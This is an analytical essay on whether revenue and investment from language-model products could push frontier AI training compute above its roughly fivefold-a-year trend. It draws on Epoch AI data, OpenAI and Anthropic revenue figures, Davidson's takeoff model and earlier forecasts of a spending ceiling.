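# Could revenue and investment from language-model products push AI training compute above its historical trend?

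## Training compute and its historical trend

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to produce one AI model. For the language models behind products such as ChatGPT, it has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Those products now earn their makers tens of billions of dollars a year, and companies spend hundreds of billions a year on AI chips and data centres. Some analysts expect this money to push training compute above its historical trend. Others think the trend already depends on rising funding, so new revenue will only sustain it. Still others expect the money to run short and growth to slow.

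The growth rate matters because compute has been one of the main drivers of what AI systems can do. Developers plan around "scaling laws", which are observed patterns relating a model's performance to its size, data and compute. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in the *International AI Safety Report* that a tenfold increase in training compute tends to improve performance by a predictable amount, and that this relation has held while models grew about a millionfold. It could still break at larger scales. In 2024, Jaime Sevilla and Edu Roldán, writing for Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks the inputs to AI, attributed about two-thirds of the previous decade's gains in language-model performance to scale.

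Better algorithms supplied most of the rest, though many of those may have depended on compute too. The experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggest that two changes account for 88% of the efficiency gains between 2017 and 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale. These were the move from the LSTM, an older design, to the transformer, and Chinchilla scaling, which rebalanced model size against training data. Both bring larger gains in larger training runs, so the field would have gained much less from them if its compute had not grown. Still, a model trained with less compute can sometimes perform better. Bengio and colleagues note that GPT-5 probably took less training compute than OpenAI's earlier GPT-4.5 but beat it on a range of benchmarks.

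Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out what a change in compute growth would do to forecasts. Their measure of capability is the "time horizon" used by METR, an organisation that tests AI agents: the length of software task, in human working time, that an agent completes half the time. It doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. They assume that the horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, and that efficiency improves as labs spend more compute on experiments. Horizon and compute both grew at steady exponential rates over those years, and under the model's assumptions this implies

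growth rate of time horizon = c × growth rate of R&D compute,

where c is a constant and R&D compute covers experiments and training together, leaving out the work of serving customers. If the exponential growth rate of compute halves, so does that of the horizon. OpenAI's own spending projections imply slower compute growth from about 2028. With those projections in the model, the date at which agents complete month-long tasks half the time moves from 2029 to 2033.

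The evidence for a constant c is thin, since it comes from two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, and Whitfill and colleagues do not call it decisive. The larger weakness is that the model treats compute as the only bottleneck in research, so it assumes that AI systems do not speed up research by doing the researchers' work. This assumption was more plausible in 2025 than it is now. Yafah Edelman and Luke Emberson reported in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents was doubling roughly every month. The exact dates therefore deserve little weight, but the result shows that a modest change in compute growth can compound into a difference of years.

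### Counting the operations

The unit of training compute is the FLOP, one floating-point operation: a single addition or multiplication of decimal numbers. For language models, researchers use a simple approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the words and word fragments from which it learns. The 6 comes from a counting rule in OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* (2018). In the forward pass, when the model processes a token, each parameter takes part in two operations, one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change, takes about twice as many operations, so training takes about six operations per parameter for each token.

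OpenAI released GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, in 2020. Training it took about 6 × 175 billion operations per token, or roughly a trillion FLOP. Sevilla and Roldán estimate that the whole run used 3 × 10²³ FLOP, which implies about 290 billion tokens of text.

When a developer keeps the size of the model or its data secret, researchers can estimate training compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, each chip's peak speed, the fraction of that speed the run achieved, and the length of the run. OpenAI tried both methods on AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network that trained for under a week on two graphics chips, and got 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP from one and about 5 × 10¹⁷ from the other. Estimates for recent models are much less certain. Sevilla, who directs Epoch AI, told Daniel Filan in a 2024 podcast interview that for Google's Gemini Ultra, his team guessed at the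 number of chips and the length of the run, then compared the model's test scores with those of models whose compute they knew. The two estimates agreed fairly well, but he still thought the answer could be wrong by a factor of five.

### Other things people call "compute"

Three other quantities go by the same name, and each has its own growth rate.

The total computing capacity of a frontier lab, meaning a developer of the most capable models, is all the chips it can use at a given moment, for any purpose. Epoch AI measures this capacity in H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by that of Nvidia's H100. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips, for example, count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Much of a lab's capacity goes to inference, which means running finished models for users. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*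 (2026), OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between inference and R&D in 2025, and in 2024 most of its R&D compute went to research and experiments rather than final training runs. A lab's capacity can therefore quadruple in a year while its largest training run grows by a quite different factor.

World compute is the combined capacity of all AI chips in operation. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but chips take time to install. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the total in operation at around 16 million if the delay is three months, and around 12 million if it is six. OpenAI used perhaps 10% to 15% of world compute.

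Each quarter's chip sales add computing power to that stock. The amount sold per quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after growing roughly sixfold in 2023, though Epoch AI cautions that a lull between chip generations may be depressing the latest figures. At the current rate, the computing power sold per quarter doubles every nine months. Training compute doubles in a little over five months, so using the growth rate of chip sales to estimate the growth of training runs would give a figure that is much too low.

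| Quantity | Recent size | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| One training run | About 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for xAI's Grok 4, the largest run for which Epoch AI gives an estimate | 5× since 2020 |
| One lab's whole capacity | 1.7 million H100-equivalents (OpenAI, end of 2025) | About 4× in both 2024 and 2025 |
| World compute | About 16 million H100-equivalents in operation (end of 2025) | About 3× in 2025 |
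| Chips sold per quarter | About 4 million H100-equivalents (last quarter of 2025) | 2.5× since 2024 |

The largest training run can grow faster than the world's total compute for a while, but mainly by using a larger share of the world's chips or running them for longer.

### Fivefold growth a year

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, reports that training compute for frontier language models has grown 5× a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of 4× to 6×. Over that period, the compute used to train the five largest models at any time has grown by a factor of about 10,000. Epoch AI dates each model by its public release because outsiders rarely know when training began. The trend therefore lags behind the models labs are training privately. Sevilla suggested to Filan that internal models might be two to four times larger than released ones.

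Training cost has risen more slowly, by 3.5× a year. This amortised cost includes only energy and the share of the hardware's working life that a run uses, so a company must spend far more than this to buy the cluster. The gap between 5× and 3.5× is a factor of about 1.43, and nearly all of it comes from improvements in price-performance, the computing capacity that a dollar of chips buys. Epoch AI measured price-performance separately, using chip sales and prices, and found that it improved by 49% a year in constant dollars between 2023 and 2025, or 45% in ordinary dollars. Multiplying 3.5 by 1.45 gives 5.1.

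On a logarithmic scale, higher spending accounts for a little over three-quarters of the growth in training compute. Better chips account for the rest, but their contribution is uneven. Price-performance improved by only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. A lab planning a training run during a period of slow improvement would have had to fund almost all of the increase in compute through higher spending.

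The growth in training compute can also be split by hardware use instead of cost. For leading models since 2018, Epoch AI found that the number of chips per run rose 1.69× a year, the length of the run 1.53× and the speed of each chip 1.41×. Longer runs contributed about a third of the growth on a logarithmic scale. The 3.5× growth in spending already includes their cost, because a run that occupies the same chips for twice as long costs about twice as much. Runs can't keep getting longer indefinitely, because a long enough run does worse than one that starts later on better hardware.

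The measured growth rate also depends on which years and models are included. OpenAI reported that the compute behind landmark AI results had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, roughly a tenfold increase each year, after doubling about every two years from 1959 to 2012. The faster growth started from a very small base. Most results from 2012 to 2014 used one to eight chips, and even in 2018 the hardware for the largest runs cost only single-digit millions of dollars, so many companies could afford a tenfold increase from their research budgets.

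Later estimates are lower. Sevilla and Roldán found that training compute for frontier models of all kinds grew 5.3× a year between 2010 and May 2024, slowing to about 4.2× after 2018. The 4.2× figure excludes two unusual game-playing systems, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero; including them lowers it to 3.3×. Training compute for language models alone grew much faster, at 9.5× a year from June 2017. Sevilla and Roldán attribute this to language models starting far below the largest AI systems and catching up around mid-2020. After that, the ten largest grew at about 5× a year, though Sevilla and Roldán could not rule out a rate as high as 7×. A separate test is needed to tell whether growth sped up after ChatGPT.

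The 5× figure is a reasonable baseline because it covers the period in which language models have been the largest AI systems. But it is based on a few dozen models, many of them from developers that disclosed little, and growth need not continue at that rate.

### What growth above the trend would cost

Growth would count as above trend if it stayed beyond 6× a year, the top of Epoch AI's interval, for several years. One year is too short to tell. After one year, a lab growing at 7× would use 1.4 times as much training compute as one growing at 5×, a difference well within the error on an estimate such as Gemini Ultra's. A lab on the ordinary trend would grow by the same factor in two and a half months, so a slightly early release could look like an acceleration. After three years the gap would be a factor of 2.7, which is much harder to confuse with estimation error or an early release.

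The amount of money involved depends on the starting cost. Bengio and colleagues put the computing cost of a current frontier run at about $500 million and cite projections of $1 billion to $10 billion for the next generation. Documented costs have risen more slowly than the 3.5× trend. *The price of the frontier*, a chart Dror Poleg built on Epoch AI's database, shows the cost of the most expensive known run rising about tenfold between GPT-4 in 2023 and July 2026, or roughly 2× a year after inflation. An earlier Epoch AI series for large models in general gives 2.4×. Secrecy may explain part of the gap, because these series include a run only if somebody can estimate its cost. The 3.5× figure may also overstate recent growth in spending, in which case the calculations below use too high a baseline.

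If a frontier run costs $500 million today and spending rises by 3.5× a year, a run in three years will cost about $21 billion and use 125 times as much compute. For compute to grow by 7× a year instead, with price-performance improving by 1.45× a year, spending would have to rise by 7 ÷ 1.45, or about 4.8× a year.

| Years from now | Compute at 5× a year | Cost of the run | Compute at 7× a year | Cost of the run |
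|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | $0.5 billion | 1 | $0.5 billion |
| 1 | 5 | $1.8 billion | 7 | $2.4 billion |
| 2 | 25 | $6.1 billion | 49 | $11.5 billion |
| 3 | 125 | $21 billion | 343 | $55 billion |

OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026 for all its research, training and customers. In the third year, shown in the last row, a single run on the faster path would cost $55 billion, more than that entire budget, while a run on the trend path would cost about two-fifths of the budget. The $55 billion figure depends on how fast the price-performance of chips improves. At 1.36× a year, the low end of Epoch AI's 90% interval, the same run would cost about $68 billion, and at 1.66× a year, the high end, it would cost about $37 billion.

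The extra $34 billion would put a lab's compute seven or eight months ahead of the 5× trend after three years. If growth in total R&D compute sped up in the same proportion, the relation that Whitfill and colleagues derived implies that the doubling time of METR's time horizon would fall from seven months to a little under six.

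## The case that product revenue will speed up compute growth

People who expect compute growth to speed up think product revenue can pay for it. By the end of October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had combined annualized revenue of about $131 billion, up from about $2 billion at the start of 2024. Their revenue grew faster over that period than training costs, which rise by 3.5× a year. If labs spend a constant share of their revenue on training, compute should grow faster too.

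### The feedback loop

Josh You and Lynette Bye (2026), in *An update on AI's most important number*, describe a "compute feedback loop" in which better AI brings in more revenue, which pays for more compute, which produces better AI. OpenAI describes its own business the same way in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, where it calls the cycle a flywheel.

The loop begins when a lab releases a model that can do a useful task earlier models did badly. New customers sign up, existing customers use the lab's models more, and revenue rises.

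Investors then raise their estimate of what the lab will earn. Spending can now grow faster than revenue, because investors are paying for revenue the lab hasn't earned yet. Suppose a lab earns $10 billion a year and investors expect its revenue to double annually, reaching $80 billion in three years. If a successful product persuades them that revenue will triple annually instead, they expect $270 billion. The lab can then justify more than three times as much spending, even though its current revenue hasn't changed.

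Anthropic uses this support to commit to more compute. It has $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). About $70.7 billion of this falls due in the 12 months after September 2026, which is nearly nine-tenths of the company's current annualized revenue. It expects to incur $451.6 billion by the end of 2030 and most of the rest between 2031 and 2045. Some contracts require Anthropic to pay for capacity even if it doesn't use it. These commitments make sense only if the company expects several more years of rapid growth.

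AI companies spend some of the money on compute within months. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) attributes the change to $5 billion of spending on short-term compute, equal to almost 30% of the quarter's $17.0 billion in revenue. But Anthropic may have needed much of this compute to serve customers, in which case it added little to training compute.

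In the last step, the lab trains a better model on its new compute and the cycle starts again. OpenAI's computing capacity, measured by the electric power it draws, grew from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025. OpenAI says its revenue grew about tenfold over the same period, from $2 billion. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, believes that more compute would have brought in customers and revenue sooner. Three annual figures are weak evidence for her view, because compute and revenue would also rise together if OpenAI bought as much compute as its revenue allowed.

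### When the loop would produce acceleration

OpenAI's compute and revenue both grew about 3× a year, so the loop was compounding at a steady rate. This gives exponential growth, which the historical trend already has. For growth to speed up, the loop has to compound faster. That could happen if each cycle took less time, each unit of compute earned more revenue, investors provided more money per dollar of revenue, or labs devoted a larger share of their spending to training.

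Whatever the cause, spending on training would have to grow by more than 3.5× a year. Pushing compute growth past the 6× threshold would take about 4.1× a year, if chips keep improving at their recent rate. The link to revenue is simple arithmetic:

growth in training spending = growth in revenue × growth in training spending per dollar of revenue.

If a lab's revenue quadruples but it spends a fifth less on training per dollar of revenue, its training spending grows only 3.2-fold. Compute would then grow more slowly than its historical trend.

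When investors become more optimistic, the last term in the equation rises because a lab can spend more for each dollar it earns. But each increase in optimism raises spending only once. If investors already expect revenue to triple every year, another year of tripling gives them no reason to provide more money per dollar of revenue. Several years of faster compute growth would therefore require either revenue that keeps outpacing the old spending trend or investors who become more optimistic every year.

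### The revenue record

OpenAI reportedly earned $28 million in 2022, including the first month after ChatGPT's launch. ChatGPT and then GPT-4 raised its annualised revenue to about $1 billion in 2023. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI’s revenue has been growing 3x a year since 2024*, revenue grew at a rate of 13.8× a year from March to December 2023 and about 3× a year afterwards. Chip sales also jumped in 2023.

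The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic is a better measure of demand, since Anthropic started far behind and won some customers from OpenAI. The figures below are run rates, meaning recent revenue scaled up to a full year. You and Bye give the totals up to August 2026. The last row adds Anthropic's $81 billion at the end of October to about $50 billion for OpenAI. The final column shows how fast training compute would have grown if spending on training had kept pace with revenue and chips had improved at their recent rate.

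| Period | Combined run rate | Growth, as a yearly rate | Implied growth in training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $2.1 billion to $6.5 billion | 3.1× | 4.5× |
| 2025 | $6.5 billion to $30 billion | 4.7× | 6.8× |
| January to August 2026 | $30 billion to $105 billion | 7.5× | 10.9× |
| August to October 2026 | $105 billion to about $131 billion | 2.4× to 2.9× | 3.5× to 4.2× |

The last row gives a range because the August total could date from the beginning or the middle of the month. That row covers less than three months, so it is much less reliable than the others.

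Anthropic produced most of the revenue growth in 2026. Its revenue run rate had risen from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025. It more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026, then reached $47 billion in May, according to Fortune (2026), and a reported $65 billion by the end of July. OpenAI's run rate rose from $13 billion to over $40 billion in the year to August 2026. Epoch AI had earlier found that Anthropic's revenue was growing 10× a year after passing $1 billion, compared with 3.4× for OpenAI. It cautioned that such fast growth often slows and that both companies reportedly expected slower growth in 2026. Anthropic instead grew ninefold in the first ten months of the year.

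The two companies' revenue figures aren't directly comparable. When a customer buys access to a model through a cloud platform, Anthropic counts the whole price as revenue, while OpenAI counts only the part that the cloud provider passes on. If a customer spends $100 and the provider keeps $25, Anthropic would record $100 and OpenAI $75. This makes Anthropic look larger relative to OpenAI than it is. The difference has less effect on either company's growth rate, as long as the share of sales through cloud platforms stays about the same. Anthropic's figure also overstates how much money it has for compute, because the cloud provider keeps part of that revenue.

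The companies also calculate run rates differently. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic annualises usage charges from the latest 28 days and subscription charges from one month, using internal data that nobody outside the company has verified. OpenAI combines income from active subscriptions with a yearly projection of usage, according to Landymore (2026), *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*. One good month can therefore raise either figure a lot. But Anthropic's recorded revenue gives no sign that its run rate is inflated. Four times its third-quarter revenue is $68 billion, between its run rates of about $65 billion at the end of July and $71 billion at the end of September.

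### Temporary surges or continuing growth

You and Bye offer two interpretations of this record. In the first, revenue grows in temporary surges, each starting when models become capable enough for a new use. ChatGPT started one in 2023, and coding agents started another after reaching a critical level of capability around the release of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. Each surge follows an S-curve, with adoption speeding up and then slowing as the most likely customers sign on. Growth would soon slow again unless models crossed another threshold, such as completing large projects alone or automating office work outside programming.

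The second interpretation is that growth continues because AI keeps taking on more of the economy's work, so its market doesn't fill up as the markets for earlier technologies did. Which interpretation is right depends, according to You and Bye, on how much revenue comes from better models and how much from diffusion, the spread of existing abilities to more customers. Diffusion slows within a few years, but revenue could still grow quickly if every improvement in models started a new wave of diffusion.

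Even the second interpretation has a limit. If the two companies' revenue kept tripling every year, it would approach the size of today's world economy in about six years. You and Bye use this calculation to show that either growth slows within six years or AI reshapes the economy, and they don't treat it as a reasonable forecast.

The slowdown in late 2026 favours the first interpretation. OpenAI ended November with a run rate of roughly $50 billion, about the same as two months earlier and about 20% below its internal target, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that Forlini (2026) describes in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*. The run rate had grown by 50% between the second and third quarters. People inside the company told the newspaper that customers hadn't increased their spending, and partly blamed the poor reception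 of GPT-6.2. But that model came out in mid-November, so it can't explain October's flat revenue. OpenAI replied that its run rate from business customers had doubled in the third quarter, but the plateau began when that quarter ended. OpenAI is also struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round, as we would expect from the feedback loop when a lab's growth stalls.

Anthropic kept growing, with its revenue run rate rising by $10 billion in October alone, according to TMTPost's *Anthropic：截至今年10月底，年化营收约为810亿美元* (2026), so some of OpenAI's trouble may come from losing business to Anthropic. That shift matters less for the size of the largest training run than for OpenAI, because whichever lab leads can spend the money on training. A market with one clear winner might even produce larger runs than an evenly divided one.

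But lost market share doesn't explain the whole slowdown, because Anthropic had slowed too. Its run rate grew almost 40% between May and July, but only about 9% from the end of July to the end of September. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, noted the weaker third quarter and expected growth to pick up in the fourth. October's 14% rise fits his prediction so far. Ehsan (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion Run Rate* that Anthropic warns investors its growth may slow sharply.

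You and Bye had already noticed signs of slower growth in August. The companies' combined run rate nearly doubled in the first quarter of 2026, then took about four months to double again. At the pace of August to October, the next doubling would take eight or nine months, while training spending on its historical trend doubles in less than seven.

If revenue grows in surges, it can still grow quickly on average, so a few slow months don't rule out an acceleration. From the start of 2024 to the end of October 2026, combined revenue grew by about 4.3× a year, including the slow period at the end. If training spending had grown at that rate, compute would have grown by about 6.2× a year, just above the threshold for a clear acceleration. Even if neither company's revenue grows in November or December, combined revenue will have risen 4.4-fold in 2026, close to its growth in 2025. The case for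 acceleration requires new surges often enough to keep the average up, though they needn't match the one in spring 2026. It also requires labs to add their revenue to investors' money rather than use it to raise less from investors.

### Davidson's investment ramp-up

Tom Davidson modelled a rise in AI investment before most of this revenue existed. His *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) estimates the time between AI that could automate 20% of cognitive work and AI that could automate all of it. The estimate depends heavily on how fast the largest training run grows, because in the model a run with more compute or better algorithms produces an AI that can do more tasks.

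Investment starts to grow faster when companies and governments recognise how much AI could be worth, which Davidson calls "wake up". In a summary published by Open Philanthropy, he sets wake up at the point when AI can readily automate 6% of cognitive tasks, weighted by how much people earned from them in 2020. "Readily" means businesses could profitably make the necessary changes within a year.

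Davidson expected spending on the largest training run to grow by about 2.1× a year before the trigger, from about $10 million in 2022 to about $4 billion in 2030, and by about 2.6× a year after it. The 2.6× comes from multiplying 1.25× annual growth in the world's spending on chips by 2.1× annual growth in the share of the world's compute that goes to the largest run. Davidson is inconsistent about the share's growth. Elsewhere he has it roughly tripling each year, which would make spending on the largest run grow by about 3.7× a year.

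| Input | Growth per year before the trigger | Growth per year after the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest training run | 2.1× | 2.6× to 3.7× at first, later 1.25× |
| Spending on hardware research | 1.04× | 1.19× |
| Spending on software research | 1.22× | 1.28× |

The fast phase is temporary. Davidson assumes that one training run could use at most about 10% of the world's compute, for instance by occupying 30% of all chips for four months. Once the largest run reaches that limit, spending on it can grow only as fast as the world's spending on chips. More hardware research eventually makes chips improve faster, but the full effect takes more than ten years because each year's research adds only a little to all past research.

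Training spending has historically grown at a rate close to the top of Davidson's range for the period after the trigger. His model shows how investment could accelerate, but with these numbers it doesn't imply growth much faster than today's trend. It may describe an acceleration that has mostly happened already.

If so, the change came well before the trigger in the model. Davidson estimates that automating 1% of cognitive tasks would add about $0.5 trillion a year to the world economy, so 6% would add about $3 trillion. You and Bye cite an estimate from the research firm Exponential View that the entire generative AI market is approaching $200 billion a year, about a fifteenth as much. Revenue is an imperfect guide to how much work AI could do, since customers keep some of the value and many businesses haven't yet adopted it, but investors evidently didn't wait for AI to earn trillions.

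The date of the trigger also depends on how much compute the hardest tasks need, because raising that amount can make the easiest tasks easier in the model, which it shouldn't. If automating all tasks takes a thousand times more compute than Davidson assumed, but the compute needed to automate 20% is unchanged, the model lowers the compute needed for the easiest tasks, and the trigger arrives about two and a half years earlier.

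Davidson calls his growth rates "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data". He based his estimate of growth in chip spending on the revenue of the chip manufacturer TSMC, weapons production in the Second World War and the time it takes to build a chip factory. For the share going to the largest run, he started from its growth between 2012 and 2018, which was tenfold about every 18 months, and then assumed a slower rate because larger runs are harder to engineer. He thought a hundredfold increase in one year was conceivable, for example if one company bought most of a year's output from TSMC or Nvidia, but also that a tenfold increase might take four years.

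The share can still grow. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at a precision commonly used in training. At full speed, the 16 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025 could perform about 5 × 10²⁹ operations in a year. Grok 4's training run used about a thousandth of that. The largest run could grow about a hundredfold before reaching Davidson's limit, though a lab with 10% to 15% of the world's compute would be using all its own chips before then.

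Davidson's model doesn't test whether product revenue would pay for such an increase. He writes that labs might reinvest their revenue or attract investors with impressive demonstrations, but he models neither in detail. Faster economic growth increases spending on training in the model, but the main increase in investment is an assumption. GATE, a later economic model from Epoch AI, instead calculates how much investment would be worthwhile.

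### Why releases matter

A lab that keeps a better model for internal use pays for the training run but earns nothing from customers from that model. Investors might still fund the lab if private demonstrations impress them enough. The model could also help the lab's researchers build its successor. In Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic's filing, using AI to improve AI is the company's core business plan. Using AI this way could produce better models without any sales, but the lab would still have to fund larger training runs.

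Release delays slow the loop even if the lab eventually releases every model. Suppose each turn of the loop takes a year and multiplies training compute by five. If three extra months of testing before each release stretch every turn to 15 months, compute grows by only 3.6× a year. In practice, labs begin work on the next model before they sell the last one, so the effect would be smaller. A single delay would push back the schedule without lowering the growth rate afterwards.

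## The case that growth will hold steady or slow

Most of the growth in training compute has come from higher spending, so a lab must spend about 3.5 times as much each year just to stay on the historical trend. Rising revenue may do no more than cover that increase. Some analysts therefore expect the trend to hold for as long as funding keeps growing. Others expect growth to slow, because spending that more than triples every year soon exceeds what companies, and eventually whole economies, can afford.

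### The money needed to stay on trend

At first, little of the money labs spent on training came from customers. *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* reports that the capital going to some frontier companies tripled each year. Its author was unsure whether revenue would catch up before the capital ran out. On this view, the revenue of 2025 and 2026 arrived in time to sustain the historical trend in training compute.

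Nesov (2025), in *Slowdown After 2028*, worked out what would happen if funding stopped growing. He compared the cluster of about 24,000 chips that trained GPT-4 in 2022 with the 400,000 to 500,000 newer chips planned for OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, in 2026. The second cluster has about 160 times the computing power of the first, which is growth of 3.55× a year. It costs $22 billion to $28 billion to build. If costs kept rising at the same pace, a cluster would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. Nesov thought the first figure borderline plausible and the second impossible unless AI had become far more capable by then. (These are the costs of building whole clusters, not the amortised costs of single runs.)

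Nesov expects growth to fall to 1.4× a year, the rate at which chips improve, if funding is flat. Clusters would grow about 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028, and the next 2,000-fold increase would take until 2050. One reader thought this was too pessimistic and expected 1.56× a year, because chip production would keep expanding and chipmakers would have to cut their profit margins. At that rate, the second increase would take 17 years instead of 22. Both rates are less than a third of the historical one.

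Flat funding is an extreme case. If training budgets grew by 70% a year, as capital spending by the hyperscalers (the largest data-centre owners) has recently, compute would grow about 2.5× a year. If budgets doubled every year, compute would grow 2.9× a year.

Growth could also slow because training runs stop getting longer. Edelman, speaking with Sevilla in the 2025 podcast *AI in 2040*, thought growth had probably already fallen below 5× a year, partly because a run lasting many months delays the product. Without longer runs, she estimated growth at 2.5× to 3× a year. She thought labs could keep up 5× for a couple of years by devoting entire clusters to single runs, but doubted they would want to. Both expected a run of about 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of the decade, which is 200 times the compute of Grok 4, or growth of about 2.6× a year from its release.

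The argument that growth will hold steady is weakest on revenue. The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic has grown about 4.3× a year since the start of 2024, which is faster than the trend requires. If revenue is only sustaining the trend, then labs must be spending a shrinking share of it on training, or using it to replace money they would otherwise have raised from investors. Both are possible, but the amount of money the trend requires doesn't by itself show that either is happening.

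### Earlier predictions of a spending ceiling

People have predicted since at least 2018 that training costs would soon hit a limit. All these predictions depend on the same calculation:

years until the ceiling = log(ceiling ÷ present cost of a run) ÷ log(yearly growth factor of cost).

In *Interpreting AI compute trends*, Carey (2018) calculated that the cost of the largest AI experiment would rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. OpenAI had found that the compute used in the largest experiments was growing about tenfold a year, but the price of computation was falling tenfold only every 4 to 12 years. Carey started from AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing system, which he priced at about $10 million including preliminary experiments.

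For a private company, Carey set the ceiling at $20 billion, roughly what Amazon or Google then spent on research and development in a year. For the US government he set it at $200 billion, or 1% of GDP, his estimate of the country's effort on the Manhattan Project. Companies would reach their limit in 2022 or early 2023, and the government would reach its own between 2023 and mid-2024. Specialised hardware that made computation a thousand times cheaper could buy another three or four years. (Carey made a small slip in converting growth rates. Correcting it brings these dates forward by three to six months.)

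Tenfold growth ended long before anyone came near either ceiling. In 2020, GPT-3 used only about twice as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, though Carey's trend implied several hundred times as much. The cloud company Lambda estimated that training GPT-3 cost a little over $4.6 million, according to *The cost of training AI could soon become too much to bear* (Meyer, 2024). Carey had warned that growth might stop before the dates he gave, but a shortage of money can't have been the reason it did.

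In *AI and Compute*, published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Lohn and Musser (2022) extended the same trend four years later. They assumed that compute doubled every 3.4 months, or grew about 11.5× a year, and calculated that by June 2026 one model would cost as much as the US economy produces in a year. The date moved to November 2026 if compute per dollar doubled every four years, and to May 2027 if it doubled every two years. They also estimated that by the end of 2025, training a single model would require every AI chip in every data centre for three years.

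Lohn and Musser meant this to show that the trend had to break, and they suspected it already had, since GPT-3 and its successors fell below the trend line. They were right about the break, as a frontier run in June 2026 cost around $500 million, about one sixty-thousandth of US GDP. They also expected future progress to rely far more on efficiency than on massive increases in compute, but Grok 4, released in 2025, was trained with about 1,700 times as much compute as GPT-3.

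One of their other estimates was much more accurate. They used scaling laws to calculate that a model 100 times the size of GPT-3 would need about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP and cost about $200 million. GPT-4 used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it cost more than $100 million.

By 2023, forecasters were using slower growth rates. Lennart Heim, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI, said in Wiblin and Harris (2023), *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era*, that compute was doubling every six months (4× a year) and price-performance every two to two and a half years. Together these rates imply that costs rise about 2.9× a year. Meyer reports that Heim warned that year that the hardware for one model could in theory cost more than US GDP around the mid-2030s. Growth would presumably stop well before that. Heim told Meyer that to justify spending even 1% of GDP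 on a run, "the capabilities need to be quite good". Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) gives a similar growth rate of about 3.2× a year, and its simple extrapolation reaches 1% of GDP in 2032.

It's too early to judge these later forecasts, but extrapolating from today's costs gives nearly the same dates. If a training run costs $500 million today and that cost grows 3.5× a year, it would reach Carey's $20 billion in three years, 1% of US GDP in five, and all of US GDP in a little under nine, in 2035. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier et al., 2024) found a slower longer-run growth rate of 2.4× a year. At that rate, a run would reach 1% of GDP in about seven years.

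The early forecasts failed mainly because they assumed too high a growth rate. Carey and CSET extended a trend that started from almost nothing and ended with an unusually large Go-playing system. Carey estimated that companies would reach his $20 billion cost ceiling in about four years. From the same starting cost, it would have taken six years with growth of 3.5× a year and almost nine with 2.4×.

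The early forecasters also underestimated what companies would pay. Lohn and Musser thought $2 billion was a very high price for a model, though one a government could afford. OpenAI alone has committed to about $50 billion of compute this year. Total AI capex is about 3% of US GDP, compared with 0.4% for the Manhattan Project at its peak and 0.8% for NASA during Apollo. Even so, at growth of 3.5× a year, a spending ceiling ten times higher would be reached less than two years later. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* calculates that spending on the scale of Apollo, or $244 billion a year for three years, would pay for a training run only about two years ahead of the trend.

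Optimistic forecasts have also been wrong. Meyer quotes a 2023 prediction by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that models costing over $1 billion would appear in 2024 and that a $10 billion model might follow in 2025.

Despite these mistakes, the argument that there is a ceiling is correct, since no cost can outgrow the economy forever. How useful it is in practice depends on where the ceiling is. The price of a single training run is a poor guide to that, because labs also need chips for research and for serving customers, and they compete for them with everyone else who uses AI chips.

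### How much of the world's compute the labs use

Writing for Epoch AI in May 2026, Josh You made a newer version of the ceiling argument. He starts from the fact that the best-known labs use a minority of the world's AI chips. In September, Epoch AI published these estimates for the end of 2025. The last column is based on an assumed total of 16 million H100-equivalents in operation.

| Lab | H100-equivalents | 90% interval | Share of world compute |
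|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | 6% |
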